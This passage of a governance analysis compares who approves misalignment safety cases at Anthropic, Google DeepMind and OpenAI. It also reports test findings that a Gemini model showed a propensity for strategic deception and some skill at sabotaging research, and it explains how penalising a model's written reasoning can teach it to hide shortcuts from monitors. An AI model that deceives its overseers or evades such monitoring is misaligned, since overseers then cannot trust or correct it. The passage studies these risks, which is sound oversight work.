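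The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies only to general shareholder matters and to the directors the trust does not elect. They cannot use it to choose or remove the trust's directors. The trust cannot use its share to vote on general matters. If the trust fills its four seats and the board still has seven, the trust chooses a majority of the directors and the founders choose the other three.

The seven founders vote their Class F share as a block. If most of them cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal, the final result would therefore also be 60 to 40. Ordinary shareholders decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked. The Class F share disappears once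 fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The new structure changes the board vote described above mainly by giving the founders the decisive vote on the third seat outside the trust's control. Preferred shareholders used to elect that director, who could therefore side with the trust without risking the founders' displeasure. The rule on ties may also have changed, because loops was describing the charter from before the flotation and expected Anthropic to amend it again.

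Sharma notes that the new charter also sets additional approval requirements for one of the seats the trust elects. If somebody outside the trust had to give that approval and withheld it, the trust would lose its majority and be back to three directors out of six.

The flotation also left management closely involved in the board's work. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, chairs the board. Nasdaq normally expects an independent committee to handle nominations and corporate governance. Anthropic can claim an exemption as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its directors, and it has used this to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust is meant to make the board more independent of management, but its power to elect most directors also allows an executive to sit on this committee.

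Founder control has an uncertain effect on safety because public shareholders cannot vote out the executives, whether they want faster releases or think the executives reckless. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the two executives who approve Risk Reports, are also two of the seven founders, so the effect depends heavily on whether the other five would oppose them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure and the company's mission conflict. For a typical launch, that is the chief executive, unless the directors organise a majority against him.

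### Who can overrule the trust

For years, critics could not tell how much power the trust had, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint about undisclosed terms as late as 22 October 2026, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

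Four days later, Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus. This met the demand for publication, but more than three years after Anthropic began describing the trust publicly. One document may still be missing, because loops inferred from the old charter that the trust was party to a separate "Voting Agreement", which might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) inventories the prospectus's 33 exhibits and lists the trust agreement, an agreement among the founders and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement. Anthropic may have ended that agreement when it went public or moved its terms elsewhere.

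A more serious objection is that the people the trust is supposed to restrain may be able to change its powers. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement as it then stood:

1. The trustees and the shareholders could agree to a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
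3. A supermajority of shareholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent.

The third was a deliberate failsafe. Trustees choose their own successors and have no money at stake, so somebody had to be able to stop them if they began to act foolishly or pursue their own aims. The required supermajority was to increase as the trust gained experience and the technology became more powerful. The same article calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment", which makes a failsafe reasonable.

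But the trust matters most when following the mission would cost shareholders a lot of money, which is also when they have the strongest reason to use the failsafe. A high threshold helps only if enough shareholders would refuse to use it. According to loops, the old charter required the trust's own consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders, to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. The power to override the trust therefore had to come from the trust agreement.

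The prospectus seems to confirm that the trust can be overruled and to change whose support matters in doing so. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the founders cannot do it alone, and outside investors cannot do it against the founders' wishes. This protects better against investors impatient for profit than the 2023 arrangement seemed to, but it protects less well against the founders, including the two who approve Risk Reports.

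It is hard to predict how much protection the employees add. Many may have joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and they could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. But they depend on the founders for their jobs, and Rijo reports that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. The best-known precedent is discouraging. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

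According to Sharma, an investor or group can go to court to enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and it must stay above that level until the case ends. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, 10% of all the stock would cost $150 billion. The actual threshold is somewhat lower because non-voting shares don't count, but few investors could reach it. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement without meeting this test, so if the trustees failed to act, the only others exempt from it would be the company they are supposed to check and its founders' company.

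### Slow appointments

Some critics complain that the trust has been slow to fill its seats. Anthropic explains the early years by saying that it designed the trust's powers to phase in, which let the company test the arrangement before relying on it. This explains why the trust took time to gain the right to a majority, but not why seats stay empty once the trust can fill them.

Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. The trust had added Narasimhan to the board only in April, so it appears to have had four appointees on the board for a few weeks at most. While the seat was empty, Anthropic published its August Risk Report and prepared to go public. Anthropic has not publicly explained the delay, and there may be an innocent reason for it. A good candidate needs to understand a complicated company and have no conflicts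 of interest, and loops presumes that Kreps left because of one. Still, the trust could have appointed a temporary director, and it managed to add two trustees between July and October.

Four trustees can still elect directors, so the empty fifth seat matters more for the trustees' workload. They serve part-time alongside demanding careers, which limits their time to read Risk Reports, question staff and search for candidates. A fifth trustee would help, particularly one who had worked on AI safety.

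### What the trustees know

Trustees can only object to a risk they know about, and most of what they know comes from Anthropic. An honest but mistaken Risk Report would probably mislead the trustees as it misled the executives. The directors have the same problem, although two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, see the company's work every day.

The changes in version 3.2 are Anthropic's best reply to this objection. Trustees receive regular briefings, so they can ask questions without waiting for a Risk Report. They can also request an external review to check Anthropic's account, and they receive the internal feedback on each Risk Report, which shows where staff disagreed with it. These changes are an improvement, but Anthropic still prepares the briefings, and trustees who do not suspect a problem have little reason to request a review.

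The trust also comments publicly, though so far mostly in Anthropic's own publications. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company's progress towards its mission, ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. A trustee who lost an argument in private could object publicly in the commentary, which might worry employees and customers enough to change a decision that the trust could not block.

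Sharma's advice to boards would remove some uncertainty about what happens in a dispute. Sharma says a company should decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers one and what has to change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their name and reasons before the release. Sharma also suggests that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before a launch, so that directors know whether the company can afford to wait. Anthropic has settled part of this for marginal risk by specifying who must approve it. It has not published a procedure for disagreements between the executives, the board and the trust over other launches.

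## Google DeepMind: the safety and responsibility councils

At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a misalignment safety case is good enough. This is the wording in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. The framework does not specify which people or committee this means. An earlier version gave three councils as examples of bodies that approve the company's response to a risky model. Version 3.1 no longer names them, but they are still the most likely approvers.

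### From capability tests to a decision

Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, has two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. At a Tracked Capability Level, which is new in this version, the possible harm is "significant" but not severe. Three thresholds bear on misalignment:

| Threshold | Type | A model reaches it when |
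|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | It understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control |
| Research acceleration | Critical | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Research automation | Critical | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

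Both critical levels measure how much a model contributes to AI research, so a model with no bad aims can reach them. They matter for misalignment because a company that relies on a model for research also gives it chances to corrupt that research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this threat.

The path to a decision has six steps:

1. Staff assess a new model's capabilities before its first release outside Google. They test for specific dangerous abilities, and for the research levels they can also look at how much AI has sped up Google's own work. An "alert threshold" just below each critical level gives them time to prepare.
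2. They add safeguards. Against misalignment, these can include limiting what the model has access to, monitoring its work, auditing it, and training it to behave better.
3. They assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They can consider how likely the model is to get round the safeguards, how widely people will use it, and how often similar models have misbehaved.
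4. If the model has reached a critical level, they add a safety case.
5. The governance function decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.
6. After deployment, staff send any material update to the safety case back to the governance function.

The tracked level for stealth and the critical levels for research lead to different requirements:

| | Tracked level for stealth | Critical levels for research |
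|---|---|---|
| Residual risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Approval before external deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before high-risk internal deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before further development | No | No |

Internal deployment is "high-risk" if it could enable a severe threat, for example because the model builds Google's security infrastructure or automates AI research. If engineers want a model that has reached the acceleration level to rewrite the software that protects Google's data centres, they need a safety case and an approval, even if no customer will ever use the model. If employees only want it to summarise meetings, they probably need neither. The company does not specify who decides which uses count as high-risk.

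Researchers can also keep training the model without an approved safety case. The only condition on further development is security, because someone could steal the model at any stage. The company must judge that its protection against theft is adequate, and it can do this by comparing its security with that of other developers with similar models. The governance function therefore has no stated power to stop a training run, even if the run could produce a model that it later refuses to deploy.

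Staff can skip the full capability assessment only for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, and only if the governance function would accept the risk even from a model that had reached the threshold. This exception is sensible because it makes the approver assume the worst when tests are missing.

A larger gap concerns models that are good at deception but not especially good at research. Such a model could reach the tracked level but not a critical one, and Google DeepMind could then deploy it without a safety case. The governance function would still have to approve the residual risk, which it could do either because the safeguards are adequate or because the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second reason is a trustworthiness argument, the kind a deceptive model can most easily undermine, so it is odd to drop the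 requirement for a structured argument here.

The standard for approval is also loose. The company considers safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", but it does not define that level with a number. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and says safeguards should balance safety with innovation.

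Marginal risk has a smaller formal role in Google DeepMind's misalignment decisions than in Anthropic's. When Google DeepMind assesses misuse, it can consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and less well protected. The matching list for misalignment omits this factor, though the list is only illustrative. The omission makes sense for internal deployment, since a rival's poorly protected model doesn't make sabotage inside Google less harmful.

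### When the names disappeared

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework. They differ both in whom the company names and in what needs approval:

| Version | Councils named | Who approves a safety case | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | None | Not specified | No approval step |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Three, as examples of who approves response plans | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | General release |
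| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | None | "The appropriate governance function" | External deployment, and large-scale internal deployment for models at the research levels |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | None | "The appropriate governance function" | External deployment, and high-risk internal deployment for models at the research or stealth levels |

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) described safety cases for some models but did not say who would review them. It was still "exploring internal policies" for alerting the relevant bodies when a model reached a threshold.

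The councils' names appear only in version 2.0 of the framework. Under that version, when a model reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind would send its response plan to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). These bodies would review and approve the plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

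However, response plans and safety cases are different documents. The plan sets out what the company will do about a model that is close to a critical level, and the safety case argues that the resulting safeguards are good enough. Even version 2.0 does not name the body that approves the safety case. On paper, that body could block general release, because Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) specifies that it would happen "only if it is approved". It would be natural for the same councils to approve both documents, but this is an inference.

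The "and/or" also left open how many councils had to agree, which makes a large difference. Suppose each council would wrongly approve one unsafe model in five, and their mistakes are independent (both assumptions are invented):

| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|
| All three councils must approve | 1 in 125 |
| One council, chosen in advance, decides | 1 in 5 |
| Staff can try another council after a refusal | About 1 in 2 |

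Shared mistakes would bring the three results closer together, but both the wording of version 2.0 and the shorter phrase that replaced it are compatible with any of these arrangements.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the councils' names less than eight months after they were introduced. It has no governance section and replaces "body" with "function", a word that could also describe a department or a single executive. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that version as an expansion of the risks it covers and a refinement of how the company assesses them.

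Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework restored a governance section, which is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind says it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", along with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. A member of GovAI objects in the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the section doesn't say who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The GovAI member still considers the new version an improvement overall, mainly because the tracked levels prompt action before a risk becomes severe, but notes that it is the only version the company published without a press release.

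The approver became harder to identify, but its authority over deployment grew. In version 2.0 it could hold back only a general release, so its authority did not cover most of the internal use where a misaligned model could do early damage. The later change from "large-scale" to "high-risk" internal deployment was probably another improvement, because a few engineers can give a model dangerous access without deploying it at scale.

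Google DeepMind's framework no longer explicitly mentions pausing development. In version 1.0, if safeguards were not ready in time, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else take additional measures such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent sentence, though Google DeepMind could still pause a training run.

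Google DeepMind also revised its treatment of misalignment. Version 2.0 had two critical levels for it. A model at the lower level could potentially undermine human control unless the company monitored its written reasoning, and a model at the higher level could do so even with that monitoring. Google DeepMind expected that developers would write safety cases for this risk, arguing either that a model was incapable of undermining control or that monitoring would catch it. In version 3.0, the company made both levels "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk.

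Version 3.1 turned the lower level into the tracked level for stealth, which made approval compulsory but did not require a safety case. It also removed the higher level, which is a loss for whoever has to approve a model, because the framework no longer marks the point at which monitoring a model's reasoning stops being enough.

### The three councils

According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council is a "longstanding internal review group". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, which set out the company's aims and limits in developing AI. Its remit is broad, and extreme risks from misaligned models can be only one part of it.

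The AGI Safety Council's role is closer to reviewing misalignment safety cases than the Responsibility and Safety Council's is. The two councils work together to protect against extreme risks from future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. He has the technical background to question an argument about whether a model has hidden aims.

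Much less is public about the Google Trust & Compliance Council. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave it as an example of an approver but did not describe its members or remit. Its name suggests it covers all of Google and deals with legal and regulatory compliance and users' trust. If it reviews misalignment cases, it might be more independent of the researchers who build the models, but it would probably depend on them to explain the evidence.

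| Council | Chair or leader | Remit | Stated power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Reviews work against the AI Principles | None in its current description |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Protects against extreme risks from AGI | None in its current description |
| Google Trust & Compliance Council | Not stated in the framework | Not stated in the framework | None specific to this council |

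Google DeepMind describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as "advising and partnering with" the teams behind its most important work. That wording fits an adviser better than an approver, but it does not rule out a veto. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework listed both of the company's own councils as examples of bodies that could approve response plans. A council may also have more influence than its formal powers suggest, since few product managers would want to launch a model over the chief operating officer's written objection.

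Google DeepMind names the leaders of its two councils but not the other members, and it does not say who appoints them. All three leaders are Google DeepMind executives. British nuclear operators must have at least one safety committee member who is independent of their operations, but Google DeepMind has announced no such rule for its councils.

The leaders also helped shape the rules they may now apply. Google DeepMind credits King with co-leading the work on version 2.0, and thanks Ibrahim and Legg for substantial contributions. King then co-wrote the announcement of version 3.0. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar mix of duties. At both companies, this puts knowledgeable people in charge, but an approver who finds a rule inconvenient may be able to help change it.

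### Who could overrule them

The framework does not say whether anyone can overrule the governance function. Read literally, it makes a refusal final, because a deployment that needs approval can take place "only after" the function accepts the risk. But an executive who wanted a different answer might be able to avoid overruling the function by deciding that another one was appropriate and sending the safety case there. An outsider comparing the result with the framework would find no breach.

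Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, where Ibrahim, King and Legg work. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, is above him. Either could presumably overturn a council's decision to approve or block a launch, unless an internal rule prevents this. The framework does not require the company to record or report such a reversal.

None of the four versions of the framework gives Alphabet's directors a stated role in approving a safety case. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether these include the board. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board must approve every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Alphabet's board could still intervene through its general authority over management. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the shareholder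 votes, so outside investors could not force the directors to act.

DeepMind once tried to put this kind of decision beyond Google's control. Google bought the company in 2014. In 2019, The Economist's sister magazine, 1843, reported that the two had signed an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. One idea was a structure common among non-profits, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful technology.

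In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had called off the talks, and that Hassabis had told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

Google's refusal was understandable, since it was paying for the research and would have given up control over the results. The merger made separation even harder, because the combined company builds the Gemini models that Google uses across its products. It is unclear how well the independent structure would have worked, since its members might have lacked information, as part-time trustees and directors often do. But it could have given somebody outside Google's management a say over the most dangerous models, and the framework contains no substitute.

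### What the Gemini reports record

The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a release decision made under version 3.0. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached any critical level, so no safety case was necessary. It wrote that "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment". The report's account of the decision does not mention any council.

The evidence on misalignment included the model's score on a set of research engineering tasks, which was well below the alert threshold for automating AI research. The company took this as evidence that the model could not substantially accelerate research either. Staff also tested the model's stealth and situational awareness. In one test, the model handled customer support requests and could get a higher score by breaking the rules when an automated checker was unlikely to detect it. In another, it had to find that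 its own settings limited the length of its answers, and change them. The model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness.

Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They also found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complicated sabotage. Google DeepMind's own experts reviewed the results and concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

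This is an inability argument, and a reasonable one for that model. It relies on low scores that later models can be expected to exceed, and the finding about deception would then be much more worrying. Unnamed outside testers and "internal subject matter experts" reviewed the evidence. Under version 3.0, they could not have failed the model on the stealth tests alone, because those levels had no acceptance criteria.

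The same report shows why it matters who controls the thresholds. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for helping people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Google DeepMind then revised the framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold. The company says the revised version measures real-world harm more accurately, and it may well be right. Redefining a threshold can still remove the need for extra scrutiny as effectively as an approval can, and the bodies that review such changes are also unnamed.

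By October 2026, Google DeepMind was reporting much more on misalignment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, with assessments of both the critical levels and the tracked level. It also includes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks, with a section on its key assumptions, and an alignment assessment covering cheating and overreach. This material is closer to what a safety case needs than the short exploratory section on Gemini 3 Pro.

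Two of the report's main findings are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the research while humans remain involved. If progress has not accelerated significantly, Argon should be below the acceleration level, and Google DeepMind would not have needed a misalignment safety case to release it. Approval would still have been necessary if the model had reached the tracked level for stealth.

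There therefore seems to be no public example of Google DeepMind approving a misalignment safety case. Its researchers have published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of harmful scheming, and outside reviewers later examined it, but the paper is not a record of a release decision.

An approver would also need to know how the company trained the model. Google DeepMind gives monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of an extra safeguard at the tracked level. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An approver who saw only the monitoring results would then think the model's behaviour had improved. Google DeepMind reports that it did not base rewards for Gemini 3 Pro on what the model wrote in its reasoning, apart from a penalty on length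 and some minor exceptions.

### Flexible wording and its cost

There are good reasons for the framework to say "appropriate" rather than permanently name one council. Google reorganises often, and an outdated name could be more misleading than a vague phrase. Different risks also need different expertise, and the vague wording lets the company choose the people best able to make each decision. A council that understands biological weapons may not be the right judge of whether a model can deceive its monitors, and a minor internal use may not need the same approver as a worldwide release.

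These are stronger reasons for allowing the approver to vary than for keeping it secret. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, so it could correct any outdated name during that review. It could also publish a separate list of approvers and update it after each reorganisation. If several councils share the work, it could state which one handles misalignment and whether another must agree.

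Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the approver is also responsible for the product's launch date, whether the company replaced an approver who had refused, or whether it chose the approver before or after seeing the safety case. The last of these is the most damaging, because a company that has already seen the case can choose an approver who is likely to accept it. There is no evidence that Google DeepMind has done this, and its employees may know exactly who decides, but the public cannot verify the company's claim that responsibilities are "clearly defined".

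Anthropic's policy identifies two executives as the approvers but doesn't say what happens if they disagree. Identifying them still lets critics examine their shareholdings, their other duties and their relationship to each other. Google DeepMind could allow similar scrutiny, without giving up flexibility, by stating in each model's safety report which body accepted the residual risk, on what date, and whether anyone overruled an objection. Version 2.0 gave readers three names to ask about, and introduced them with "such as" to leave room for other approvers.

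## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and vetoes over training

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, or designates someone else to decide. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which he can reject. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training under which several senior leaders could each veto a training run. OpenAI has not explained how the two procedures relate to each other.

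### From test results to a recommendation

The release procedure comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI uses the framework to manage severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

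Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
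2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for more, such as tests by outside experts.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers how severe harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend deployment, request further evaluation, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.
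5. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize". It also asks the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This puts some pressure on a safety reviewer to find a way to approve, though it would be a reasonable request to make of engineers.

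The group considers what other companies' models already make possible, so it can take marginal risk into account. OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release and its weaker safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI requires no additional approval, whereas at Anthropic the board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

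The Safety Advisory Group has more authority early in the process than at the end. It approves the descriptions of how each capability could lead to disaster, and it has the final say on whether the framework covers a borderline model. If it concludes that a model is below the High threshold, it can recommend no further action, and nobody has to write a new Safeguards Report. A mistake at that point could matter more than bad advice later, because it could prevent the later review from happening.

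### The misalignment part of the case

OpenAI's version of a misalignment safety case is the part of the Safeguards Report about a model that causes harm on its own. The framework offers five claims that staff could make, and they match three of the kinds of argument that Buhl and colleagues describe:

| Claim | Kind of argument | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out harmful tasks by itself | Inability | It fails tests of long, independent work |
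| It applies human values in unfamiliar situations | Trustworthiness | Testers look for deception and find very little |
| It follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Trustworthiness | It behaves as users intended in large-scale use |
| People and AI monitors would catch and stop it | Control | Testers build a deliberately hostile agent, and the monitors detect it |
| It lacks the access it would need | Control | Testers fail to break through the restrictions on it |

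Staff have to cover every plausible route to severe harm that they know of, but they need only one claim for each. A report could therefore rely entirely on the claim that the model has good values, even though a deceptive model could fake them. The Safety Advisory Group could reject such a report, but the framework doesn't require it to.

It is also unclear when OpenAI has to make a misalignment case. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A model has High self-improvement capability if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but such a model needs only security controls. By contrast, Anthropic's old policy required an affirmative case for a model that could do a junior researcher's job.

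One provision might close this gap. If a model is over any threshold and can also work independently for long periods, OpenAI may require a misalignment report. But OpenAI lists the report only as a "potential response", and it is still learning to measure how well models can work independently for long periods.

Unclear wording in the framework has already led to a dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied this and said that the model's safety report had clarified ambiguous language in the framework. OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but a rule offers little protection if the company can decide what it means in the same document that explains why a model complies with it.

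### One person called "Leadership"

Version 2 of the framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as "the CEO or a person designated by them", so one person can accept the remaining risk and order a launch. The framework does not name a designee.

Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership can renew, so a chief executive could let a persistent critic's term end instead of removing that person. The role of chair is supposed to rotate. The framework does not name the chair or the members, or say how many members there are.

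The chair "makes any final decisions needed" for the group. If five of six members opposed a launch and the chair supported it, the group could apparently still recommend the launch. Altman could then approve the model despite most members' objections and accurately report that he had followed the group's recommendation.

Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot delay a launch by refusing to finish its review. The group therefore has no power to approve or veto a release. Its formal role is most like that of a British nuclear operator's safety committee, except that OpenAI has no explicit duty to tell anyone outside the company when it rejects the group's advice.

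Employees might find out if Leadership rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice against a launch. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and staff can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it does not specifically promise to include the group's advice.

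If a risk of severe harm develops suddenly, OpenAI can ask the Safety Advisory Group to review a report urgently, and the group's chair works with Leadership on an immediate response. The urgent review gets advice to Altman sooner but does not let the group stop anything itself.

The chief executive or his designee also decides on proposed changes to the framework, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the equivalent policy.

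### What changed from the 2023 version

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, shortly after its directors dismissed and then reinstated Altman. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes its plan for a dedicated Preparedness team that would test the limits of models and write reports. Aleksander Madry led the team. According to a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore, he planned to send monthly reports to the new advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board.

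| | 2023 version | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The Preparedness team | No team named |
| Main documents | Monthly reports | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports for particular deployments |
| Who receives the recommendation | Altman and the board | Leadership, with "visibility into processes" for the board committee |
| Who decides | Altman and his leadership team | The chief executive or a designee |
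| Can the board reverse the decision? | Yes | Yes |

The new Safeguards Reports are an improvement because each has to explain why a specific deployment is safe, whereas a monthly report may not match any particular launch. OpenAI also now assesses how well each safeguard works, instead of just repeating its capability tests on the protected model. But the board appears to no longer be a direct recipient of the group's recommendations, which makes it easier for directors to miss a disagreement.

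In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework again to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published the new version, so version 2 still governs releases. Its later announcements have covered narrower subjects, such as a 9 November item on its *Safety* news page about Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

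### Legal duties and internal use

A second OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company aims to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

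Loss of control is one of OpenAI's four risk categories and has three tiers. At the second tier, a model can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. Google DeepMind removed a similar top level from its framework in April 2026. OpenAI has kept its third tier, but describes its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement.

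The policy applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. This is the right risk to cover, because it is the main danger from a misaligned model inside the company. However, OpenAI does not say what those cases are.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes could make that reasoning fail. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group inform this justification, which is close to a safety case. Listing the foreseeable changes is particularly useful because staff then know when to reopen the question. A model that passes "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but OpenAI does not say who approves it. For details of deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the final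 decision to the chief executive or his designee.

The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes. They and the Safety and Security Committee also see important changes to the policy. OpenAI describes both roles as oversight, so neither body has to approve a model before staff start using it.

### Vetoes over training runs

The Preparedness Framework mostly concerns deployment, but a model can do harm while OpenAI is still training it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and may run code or use other software tools to do so. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well.

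On 28 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier training run of this kind. A summary for a Chinese financial news site by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case. It covers how the team trains the model to behave well, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
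2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
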